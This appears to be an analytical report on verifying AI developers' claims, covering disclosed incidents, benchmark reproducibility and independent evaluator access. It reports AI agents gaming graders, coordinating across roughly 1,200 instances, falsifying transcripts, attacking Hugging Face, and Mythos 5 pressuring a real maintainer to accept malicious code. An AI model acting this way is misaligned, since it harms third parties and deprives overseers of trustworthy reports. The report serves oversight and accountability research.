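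Sometimes the developer's account is the only one available. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a group Anthropic named GTG-1002, which had used Claude to attack organizations chosen by human operators. Anthropic believed this was the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale". In an earlier case, humans had still directed the operations.

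SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reported that the group had automated 80–90% of the intrusion process, and that Anthropic had "high confidence" that the group was sponsored by the Chinese state. The percentage describes how much of the work the AI did, not how often the intrusions succeeded. The group tried to break into about 30 targets, and The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) says that "a subset" of these attempts succeeded, which leaves the success rate unclear.

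This case is in one respect more worrying than any laboratory test, because the ordinary safeguards on a commercial product apparently failed when the attackers manipulated Anthropic's coding tool into helping them. But outsiders could check very little of the 13-page report. Security researchers complained that it had no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as addresses and file signatures that defenders can use to look for the same attacker in their own systems. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold some details, such as protecting the victims, but without those details the public had to trust the company about who the attackers were and how much the AI had done alone. Whether a case is the "first documented" also depends on who is looking, because a developer that monitors its users and publishes what it finds will document more firsts than one that does neither.

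The Hugging Face break-in shows how much an outside account can add. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, disclosed that autonomous AI agents had breached its systems, and OpenAI later confirmed that they came from one of its internal cyber evaluations. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) presented the event as AI breaking out of the test lab and quoted Logan Graham of Anthropic, who had told his team to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident."

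OpenAI gave its own account in a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and in a written report. It also let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, work at its offices for six days. METR published their findings as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In a blog post of the same title, Willison (2026) wrote that OpenAI's report mostly repeated the talk, while METR's had many new details, the biggest being the number of agents involved.

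METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a way to make the automated grader pass them anyway. They attacked mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal the answers. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that the agents had a universal way to cheat within four hours and then spent days trying to get the grader to accept it. The agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, so the logs were not fully reliable evidence.

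Most of the agents' work in this incident was aimed at getting a passing score, whereas "breaking out" suggests that they wanted to escape. They cheated for much the same reason as the coding agents that copied fixes, though the consequences for outsiders were far worse.

The 700 agents that joined the attack were a small share of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. If there were at least 20,000, no more than 6% used the message board and no more than 3.5% joined the attack. Of the agents that used the board, 58% joined. The lower percentages roughly indicate how common the behavior was across the whole experiment, while the 58% is more relevant to what happens once agents can see others cheating and coordinate with them.

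METR's account was itself selective, because OpenAI set the dates under investigation. The investigators did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information and limited METR to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. METR says its report notes every removal that was important to its conclusions. It took no payment, though it used free computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice, once to give them a fuller set of transcripts. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* objected to the restrictions and proposed compulsory investigations of serious incidents, with the same editorial independence as the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

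### Which conditions reach the reader

AISI's incident came to light on 28 July 2026, when its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI's *Incident Report*, published a week later, explains that the institute had been comparing two simulated networks, using seven models and 122 runs. It had deliberately turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Its figures give this breakdown:

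| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate was 8%, but it was 21% for Mythos 5 and 3% for Sol. These rates are a rough guide at best. If the runs had been independent, chance would have produced a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But they weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going outside the intended scope.

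Most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public software project. The agent used fake identities to pressure a human maintainer, who refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Press accounts differed more in their headlines than in their facts. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) names both companies equally, although Anthropic's model took 17 of the 19 actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* suggests an escape, but the article explains that AISI had enabled internet access and that no agent had broken out of its test environment. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* uses AISI's own term, and the article notes that neither model was on sale in the form AISI had tested. Together,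 the three articles reported most of the test conditions, but their headlines conveyed only that this was a test.

Developers can also use the test conditions to excuse a model's behavior. OpenAI pointed out that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what internet use was allowed. AISI agrees that this may have contributed, but says the faulty setup does not fully explain the behavior, because some agents acted this way even when they had the information needed to solve the task properly.

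AISI's follow-up in October weakened the excuse further. *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, in The Indian Express, reports that AISI edited the summary of the agent's earlier work to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the attack rate did not fall. When AISI asked Mythos 5 whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often said yes and continued anyway. In its reasoning, it often treated the target as simulated despite the evidence. Anthropic replied that its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately.

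Anthropic's own analysis produced a much higher percentage. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. Each replay started from a run that was already close to the attack, so 83% is not the rate at which Mythos 5 attacks strangers in cyber tests. Only 9 of the original 43 runs included any unsanctioned action. The comparison with the other models is more useful, because it suggests that the situation alone was not enough to cause the attack. It may still exaggerate the difference, since Mythos 5 was continuing its own work and the other models were taking over work that Mythos 5 had started.

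AISI built the 100 simulated scenarios described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) to find out how common such attacks are. Other models besides Mythos 5 also carried out attacks in simulations.

Headlines about what a model can do can also leave out the conditions behind the result. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no deliberately planted attack path. Engadget's headline, *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, used the time from the fastest of 12 runs. The article itself gives the median time as about 15 hours.

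Engadget also mentions that the models ran without their usual safeguards. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that no human defenders were watching the network, a standard Windows protection was off, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

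The difference between five hours and 15 matters little to most defenders, and 12 successes in 12 attempts imply a true success rate of at least about 74% under those conditions. The lack of defenders in AISI's test matters much more, because a real security team might have noticed an intruder during those 15 hours. The test gives no evidence about whether it would.

### Whether alarming results are advertising

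Many critics suspect that AI companies publicize frightening results because such results make their products look powerful. The suspicion has some basis. Customers who read that Claude did most of the work in a state-backed hacking campaign also learn how much Claude can do. The Indian Express describes Anthropic as preparing to sell shares to the public, which gives it a reason to look formidable. OpenAI used Sol's misconduct to sell an upgrade, publicizing the model's 48% failure rate when it had a replacement to launch that scored 0%. Socket remarked that the previous flagship had become "the cautionary example used to usher in its replacement."

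Advertising explains why developers publish results that show a model's skill better than it explains why they publish results that show disobedience. A model that can break into a hardened network may impress a company that wants to automate its security testing, but the company won't want a model that attacks strangers on its behalf. If advertising were the only motive, developers would publish the first kind of result and withhold the second. OpenAI's launch announcement fits that prediction fairly well. Anthropic's blackmail study doesn't, although it included 15 other models and so made competitors look bad too.

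Advertising for a developer also cannot explain why AISI published the Astra result, since AISI sells no models and the finding contradicted OpenAI's portrayal of its product. AISI does have an interest in alarming discoveries, which help justify its existence. It wrote that the July incident was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". But the report also exposed AISI's own mistakes, including a faulty prompt and monitoring not designed to catch such behavior in real time.

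Developers can answer that they have a duty to publish because they are often the only ones who know. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators, calls that incident a "major warning shot". Keeping quiet about it would have left other companies to make the same mistakes. It would also have rewarded silence by making the silent company look safer than a candid one.

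There is some evidence that a lack of reported misbehavior is misleading. Every model in AISI's July 2026 study of cheating on cyber tasks tried to cheat, with GPT-5.6 Sol doing so in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios. By October, Meta, Google and China's Moonshot AI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing undesired behavior by their agents, according to The Indian Express. The lack of earlier reports from Meta, Google and Moonshot was therefore not good evidence that their models behaved well. This doesn't show that the companies had concealed anything, because they may not have known about the behavior until the first disclosures prompted them to look.

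If companies are punished for candor, they may disclose less in future. METR relies on good relationships with developers, and was aware that a harsh report might discourage them from inviting outsiders to investigate the next incident. It says this concern influenced its drafting and redactions, although it stands by its conclusions. Candid companies can also expect ridicule. After listing incidents disclosed by or involving OpenAI and Anthropic, Help Net Security joked that the companies might be competing to cause the biggest one.

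A reputation for dangerous models can hurt a developer's business as well as help it. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 over national security concerns, and Anthropic had to suspend access until the government lifted them at the end of the month. Kumari doesn't say whether Anthropic's publications prompted the controls.

Disclosures have increased so far, but this is weaker evidence than it seems against the worry that developers will disclose less, because in the most prominent cases someone outside the company already knew. Hugging Face disclosed its breach before OpenAI confirmed where the agents had come from, and a software maintainer had seen the malicious code from AISI's test. A better test would be how many incidents developers disclose when no outside victim could reveal them.

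Other evidence could help separate the explanations. Comparing a company's internal test results with its published ones would show whether it publishes displays of power more readily than signs of disobedience. Researchers could survey readers on whether a story about a misbehaving model made them more or less willing to buy the model. They could also check whether reporters give as much space to reassuring results as to alarming ones. The cases here can't settle these questions because they all became news.

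A selfish motive wouldn't make a result false. Even if the company's aim was to sell Astra, Sol's 48.2% is still useful information about Sol. The motive matters more for judging what the company may have left out.

### What a reader needs to weigh such a result

A percentage should be reported with the number of runs and the number of different situations tested. A hundred runs of one blackmail scenario and one run in each of a hundred scenarios both produce a percentage out of 100 runs, but only the second indicates how widely the behavior occurs. The starting point also matters, as the 83% for Mythos 5 shows. The published claim about the GPT-6 Astra runs on Zero Energy is that the model solved every run it completed, so a careful reader would also want to know how many it didn't complete.

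The conditions of a red-team test include the safeguards, internet access, reasoning effort and exact instructions. A test without safeguards is relevant to a developer that uses the model internally without them, but a customer needs to know how often the same behavior occurs with the safeguards on.

Testing other models in the same simulations helps show whether a result is due to the model or the test. AISI's 29.2% would be harder to interpret without the 6.3% for Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. If every model had scored about 29%, the scenarios would more likely have been the cause.

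Readers also need to know how many runs there were, or will be. A model that misbehaves in 6.3% of runs has about a 50% chance of doing so at least once in 11 independent runs. If someone launches 20,000 agents at once, a rate of one in a thousand would mean about 20 misbehaving agents. At Hugging Face, the agents were also able to recruit others.

The number of unreported tests is the hardest thing to find out. Suppose a team runs 50 scenarios once each, and each run has a 2% chance of producing a shocking transcript. The team has a 64% chance of getting at least one, and if it publishes only that one, readers can't tell how many scenarios it tried. Measuring a rate across a whole set of scenarios, as AISI did for Astra, avoids much of this problem.

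Publishing uneventful results helps too. After its models reached outside systems in four incidents, Anthropic searched its evaluation transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Anthropic found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Outsiders would still have to trust Claude's review of Claude models, but the search gives some idea of how rare such incidents were in Anthropic's tests, which the transcripts of the four incidents alone could not show.

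## What an independent evaluator would need, and who has to provide it

Developers rarely publish enough for an outsider to check what they say about their models. *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury's paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, examines 61 claims about performance, safety and reliability from 16 public documents by 12 developers. It scores each claim on a six-field rubric designed to measure whether an outsider could reproduce the claim using just the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable.

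The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat it. A developer might call its model the best for coding without saying on which test, leave out how many attempts the model had, or report a score on an internal benchmark that nobody else can run.

The sample is only 61 claims, and Chaudhury calls the study a proof of concept. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 31%, and the real uncertainty is larger because claims in the same document tend to share its faults. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule analyzed 412 claims from 68 model cards on the Hugging Face platform and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford project that runs its own tests. Mahule rated 38.1% of the claims well supported and 20.1% unsubstantiated, with the rest in between. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3% well supported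 and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two studies used different documents and scales, so 21% and 38% aren't directly comparable, but most claims fell short in both. Those claims may still be true, but readers have to take the developer's word for them.

### Five levels of checking

The easiest check is to compare the claim with the developer's description of the model version, harness, effort setting and number of attempts. An outsider could learn this way that Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 came from OpenAI's own harness, which OpenAI disclosed in a footnote. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points to similar notes about contamination. OpenAI marked GPT-5.5's SWE-Bench Pro score with a warning about evidence of memorization, and Anthropic disclosed that its screens had flagged some SWE-bench problems for Claude Opus 4.7. Such notes reveal a possible problem, but not how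 much it affected the score.

An evaluator with the saved trajectories can re-grade them without running the model again. METR did this when it measured GPT-5.4's time horizon. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that the estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 once METR stopped counting successes that came from exploiting the test. An evaluator can also apply a stricter standard than the original tests, as the project maintainers did in METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026).

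Re-running the test with the same harness shows whether the reported score was right, but small details of the harness can affect the result. For example, Epoch AI, which publishes its prompt and logs for SWE-bench Verified, tells the model not to modify the tests. Without that instruction, a model might reorganize the code sensibly and still fail, because the grader uses the project's original tests.

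Re-running a test with better elicitation can reveal ability that the first setup missed. According to OpenAI's playbook, when the UK's AISI raised the token budget on its simulated networks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget.

The last level is to test the model on private tasks it can't have seen. Scale AI's 858 held-back SWE-Bench Pro tasks could be used for this.

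The table shows which failures each level can catch. "Partly" means that the check catches some cases, or raises a suspicion without settling it.

| Level | Misreporting | Harness effects | Grader error | Contamination | Answer retrieval | Weak elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the method | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Re-grading saved trajectories | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
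| Re-running with the same harness | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Re-running with better elicitation | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Testing on private tasks | No | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |

Most people use "replication" to mean re-running the developer's test, but this catches only misreporting, because every other fault recurs and produces the same score. Epoch's GPQA comparison suggests that large misreporting is uncommon, so an evaluator who can do only one check of a coding score would usually learn more from re-grading the logged attempts. Re-grading requires no new model runs and can expose both wrong grades and copied fixes. However, it can't reveal attempts that the developer left out, and it depends on logs that an agent may have falsified, as some agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

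Private tasks reveal contamination only if they are about as hard as the public ones. Otherwise a lower score may just reflect harder tasks, which is the problem with comparing Astra's results on the old and new versions of ExploitBench. For a low cyber score, better elicitation is the most useful check, because a reader mainly needs to know whether somebody else could get the model to perform better.

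### How small an error a re-run can catch

Suppose a developer reports 80% on the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, and an evaluator runs the test once with the same harness. By the usual formula, each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the gap between two independent runs has a standard error of about 2.1 points. The gap is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 times that, or about 4.1 points. A result of 75% would therefore differ significantly from 80%, but a result of 77% would not.

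Even if a developer exaggerated its score by 4.1 points, the evaluator would miss it about half the time, because chance would push the measured gap below the threshold as often as above it. The exaggeration would have to be about 6 points for the evaluator to have an 80% chance of catching it.

Per-task results make much smaller gaps detectable. Both runs use the same tasks, so chance in the choice of tasks cancels out, and only the tasks on which the runs disagree affect the difference in scores. Suppose two runs of one model typically disagree on 10% of tasks, or 73. If chance alone decides which run passes each of these, the difference between the totals has a standard deviation of √73, or about 8.5 tasks, which is 1.2 percentage points. The smallest detectable gap then falls to about 2.3 points, or about 1 point with five runs on each side.

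The developer already has these per-task results and could easily publish them. Without them, a single re-run is precise enough to measure the largest effects, such as the 14 points Opus 4.8 lost when Cursor blocked its access to the answers, but not to confirm a 2-point lead in a launch table.

### What the evaluator needs to have

| Need | Purpose | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| The exact model version | Testing the model that earned the score | Developer |
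| A version without safeguards | Telling refusals from failures | Developer |
| Full trajectories, including reasoning | Finding cheating, grader errors and deliberate underperformance | Developer |
| Harness, prompts and settings | Reproducing the number | Developer |
| A budget for staff and tokens | Repeated runs and serious elicitation | Developer, donors or government |
| Time before release | Findings that can still affect the launch | Developer |
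| Tasks the model hasn't seen | Ruling out remembered and copied answers | Benchmark owner or evaluator |
| Freedom to publish | Letting the public hear unfavorable results | Developer, by contract |

To check a coding score for a model already on sale, the hardest things for an evaluator to get are the trajectories and per-task results from the developer's own runs, along with the harness if it isn't public. To check a cyber score, the evaluator often needs the developer's permission before starting.

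OpenAI has provided much of this to selected organizations. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that cyber and biology testers received early versions of GPT-5 both with and without safeguards. Some organizations could also read the model's reasoning, which can reveal deliberate underperformance that its answers wouldn't show. METR and Apollo Research have had this kind of access in OpenAI evaluations since GPT-5.

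OpenAI also advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models, and asks anyone measuring their capability to include at least one run in Codex. This is sensible for finding out what a model can do, but less suitable for comparing developers. OpenAI's playbook suggests Codex as a possible shared harness for coding agents, but OpenAI built Codex around its own models, so it could easily favor them.

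Time is often the scarcest of the things an evaluator needs. Apollo had three days with Astra, which was enough to run a prepared test but left little time to find out why a result looked odd.

### Who pays, who grants access and who may veto

An evaluator can be a separate organization and still depend on the developer for money, access or permission to publish.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's mathematics benchmark, but Epoch disclosed this only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark for its o3 model. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Some mathematicians who wrote problems for the benchmark hadn't known about OpenAI's role, and Epoch admitted that it should have been more open.

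Nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. In April 2025 Epoch tested the released version of o3 and measured about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had announced. OpenAI had tested a different version in December, so the gap doesn't prove that the first score was wrong, but it shows why an evaluator needs the exact model behind a reported score. OpenAI's funding didn't stop Epoch from publishing an unflattering result. The secrecy did more harm than the funding, because readers of the original claim couldn't take the relationship into account.

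OpenAI says it offers payment to all its outside assessors, either directly or as free use of its models, and that some decline. Payment never depends on the result, but a contractor that hopes for more work has a reason to avoid upsetting its client. OpenAI also reviews and approves what assessors publish. Irregular published its GPT-5 assessment after such a review.

The contract excerpts OpenAI published require an assessor to get its written approval before publishing anything, which goes further than the check for confidentiality and factual accuracy that OpenAI describes. The assessor also can't disclose confidential information, including the outputs of any model version that OpenAI hasn't released to the general public. A version without safeguards is normally never released, so its outputs, which a reader would most want to see when judging a cyber claim, would stay confidential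 even after the ordinary version went on sale. OpenAI doesn't always use this power to suppress criticism, since it approved METR's report on how often GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. But readers can't know what an assessor left out, expecting OpenAI to refuse approval.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and other specialists signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*. The letter asks that evaluators have full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. It also asks that AI companies not own or govern evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that payment not depend on evaluators' findings.

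Few evaluators with deep access clearly meet all of these conditions:

- METR doesn't take payment for such work, but METR's *Featured Research* page acknowledges that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. It relies on the companies' cooperation and has been modest about its role. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, an older post, it said that it had not intended to claim "to have audited anything".
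- Accenture, a consulting company, is Anthropic's first announced embedded evaluator, meaning that its staff will work inside the company. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two already run a joint business group. That conflicts with the letter's condition on other business.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will work inside OpenAI, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that Goodfire turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI for over $5 billion, which suggests that it values its independence.

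Vals AI and other testers that use ordinary public access are freer than the embedded evaluators because they don't need the developer's approval to publish, but they see much less. Their limited access matters more for a restricted cyber model than for a coding benchmark, where public access is enough for most checks.

### Better reporting or outside measurement

Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests contain, what the benchmark's owner did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the developer would also report a separate score for that part.

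As Ganhotra notes, OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro didn't come with a label for each task, so an outsider can't remove the broken tasks and recalculate the scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the rest.

Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on its internal Expert-SWE test, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It didn't give rivals' scores or describe how it chose and checked the tasks. It also didn't disclose the number of tasks, so readers can't tell whether the 4.6-point improvement is large, or even more than chance.

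An audit trail mainly describes the benchmark. OpenAI's playbook covers the particular run, and asks outside evaluators to report:

- the claim that the test is meant to support
- the kind of tasks
- the model, effort setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, including attempts, tokens, time and cost
- how they tried to get the model's best performance
- how they checked for cheating, contamination, refusals and deliberate underperformance

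Developers could apply this list to their own launch posts. The playbook recommends comparing models on a shared harness, or clearly labeling the results when the setups differ. OpenAI's own launch table for Astra, published about three months later, had neither a shared harness nor such a label for ARC-AGI-3.

Other standards cover different parts of the record. STREAM (2025) sets out what a developer should report about tests for dangerous capabilities, but its first version covers chemistry and biology, not coding or cyber. *Audit Cards* (2025) focuses on evaluators, and found that most existing reports left out evaluators' conflicts of interest and how much access they had. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) combines information about benchmarks, models and test runs in one record, with signals for how reproducible and comparable each score is. Its monitoring tool already covers 101,843 results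 from 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

These standards make a method easier to read but don't change who does the measuring, so a complete and well-organized report can still contain a score that nobody else has reproduced.

The European car safety program Euro NCAP measures cars' safety independently of their manufacturers. It has published crash-test ratings since 1997, and carmakers cooperate because a good rating helps sell cars. In a similar system for AI, a developer would give an outside body its model at least a week before launch. The body would run the benchmarks on a standard harness and, if the developer wished, on the developer's own harness as well. It would publish all the scores on launch day, whatever they were.

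ARC Prize did something similar for Astra when it published results from both harnesses on launch day, so the arrangement is practical.

Unlike a car test, a benchmark loses value once its tasks reach the training data, so the testing body would need a steady supply of new tasks. It would also have to confirm that the model on sale is the one it tested.

Outside measurement also wouldn't fix a bad test. An independent body running SWE-Bench Pro in early 2026 would have produced fair comparisons on a faulty benchmark. Ganhotra's audit trail addresses that fault, and the crash-test model addresses unequal harnesses and selective publication, so using both would work better than using either alone.

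### What developers object to

Outside testing creates security risks, as AISI's July 2026 incident showed. In response to such incidents, OpenAI announced a review of its rules for outside testing, including when evaluators may use the internet or test with lowered safeguards and how quickly they must report a problem.

Stricter isolation is a reasonable demand, but the record doesn't show that testing is safer when the developer does it. OpenAI's own evaluation led to the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models also reached outside systems during tests. Re-grading saved trajectories creates almost none of this risk, because no agent is running.

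The misuse objection is strongest in cyber, where a trajectory can contain a working attack on software that nobody has fixed yet. Ordinary coding trajectories rarely pose the same danger. The danger is a good reason to limit who sees cyber trajectories, but a weaker reason to keep the evaluator from publishing the score, the number of attempts, the harness and the share of successes that came from cheating.

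Cost is an obstacle to independent evaluation mainly when the test is unusual. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI trained versions of it to be as dangerous as possible so it could see what an attacker might achieve. Few outside groups have the computers or skills to repeat that, so OpenAI asked outside groups to review its methods and results over several weeks, and changed the training process in response. For an experiment this expensive, reviewing the method may be the best outsiders can do. Repeated runs of a standard benchmark such as ExploitBench cost far less, and the expense is trivial for a company launching a major model.

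Companies appear willing to spend money on evaluation. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Trade secrets have caused the sharpest disputes. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, says OpenAI and Anthropic feared that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having the company's employees watch the evaluators work and barring people embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

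Barring an evaluator from working inside both companies might protect secrets, but it would also make fair comparisons harder. A single evaluator could run both models on the same harness with the same budget. Two separate evaluators would have to agree on every setting, or readers would again be comparing scores from different tests.

Checking a score also requires access to fewer secrets than judging how a company trains its models. The evaluator needs the harness, prompts, per-task results and trajectories, but not the model's architecture. Contamination is the main exception, because the most direct check is to search the training data for the benchmark's answers. An evaluator could do that on the developer's premises and publish only the number of tasks whose answers it found. Some information will still be both commercially valuable and relevant to the result. If the developer removes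 any of it, the evaluator should at least be able to tell readers so and explain how the removal affects the conclusion.

### What the September 2026 pledges have produced

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) set out mechanisms for outsiders to verify AI companies' claims six years before the largest developers promised to embed evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

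On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications, according to sources cited by Reuters. Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic said that this description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports.

The resulting arrangements differ in how much evaluators can see and publish, but nearly all of them concern safety practices and not benchmark scores:

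| Evaluator and developer | Stated subject | Coding or cyber scores in the stated scope? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Possibly, where a risk assessment relies on them |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Chemical and biological weapons risk | No |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model evaluations, red-teaming, alignment and safeguards | Possibly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly undermine control, and whether OpenAI would notice | No |
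| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and its monitoring | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | No |

METR has the broadest access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR's team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they can't access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

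Those terms don't apply to every evaluator working with Anthropic, which is developing three tiers of access. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, is in the lowest tier and needs approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after its current review.

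METR had already examined some of Anthropic's non-public evidence before this agreement. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR assessed claims that rested partly on Anthropic's internal tests of AI research skills, and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on evidence the public couldn't see. An evaluator could treat a private cyber score the same way, confirming or disputing the result without publishing the tasks.

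OpenAI's program is narrower. In September, Sam Altman promised that evaluators would have "employee-like access", and on 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project that will examine, among other things, how well OpenAI's tests detect reward hacking, in which a model exploits the test to score well. Of the four agreements, Transluce's bears most directly on the quality of coding scores, but it examines the model's behavior rather than the size of any score.

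In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organizations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having substantive conversations with employees OpenAI hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

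Apollo's publication terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, similarly give Apollo some freedom and OpenAI some control. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something. Mowshowitz welcomes the program and thinks OpenAI chose good partners, but argues that it doesn't fulfill Altman's pledge.

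These restrictions would hinder an investigation of a company's decisions more than a check of a score, because the evidence for a score is mostly in logs. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors model checkpoints, source code and evaluation data where their work requires it. Those materials are much of what an evaluator would need to check the Astra launch table, but no assessor has that task.

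### Whether any law reaches a benchmark score

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which several AI companies signed in September 2026, commits them to working with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI describes its commitment as independent assessments of its safety controls. By that description, the accord covers a cyber test only if the company's safety controls depend on the result, and it does not cover a coding score in a launch post.

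Government guidance doesn't require developers to give evaluators access either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), whose ten members include the US, the UK and the European Union, has issued best practices for outside evaluators. These practices can make evaluations more consistent, but a developer can still refuse access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, supports outside assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the decision to its member companies.

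Illinois SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. If the auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety rules, they could ask for the evidence behind a low cyber score, since those rules often depend on such scores. They would have little reason to examine SWE-Bench Pro. California's auditor registry could help establish who is qualified to do an audit, but being listed doesn't by itself give an auditor the right to see a model or its logs.

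The EU has the strongest power to demand access. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint independent experts to do it, to check whether the developer is complying with the Act or to investigate systemic risks. It can require access to the model, including its source code. The Commission could use this power to check a disputed cyber result, but it could probably check a coding score only if the score mattered to the model's legal classification or risk assessment. It doesn't have to publish a corrected score for buyers.

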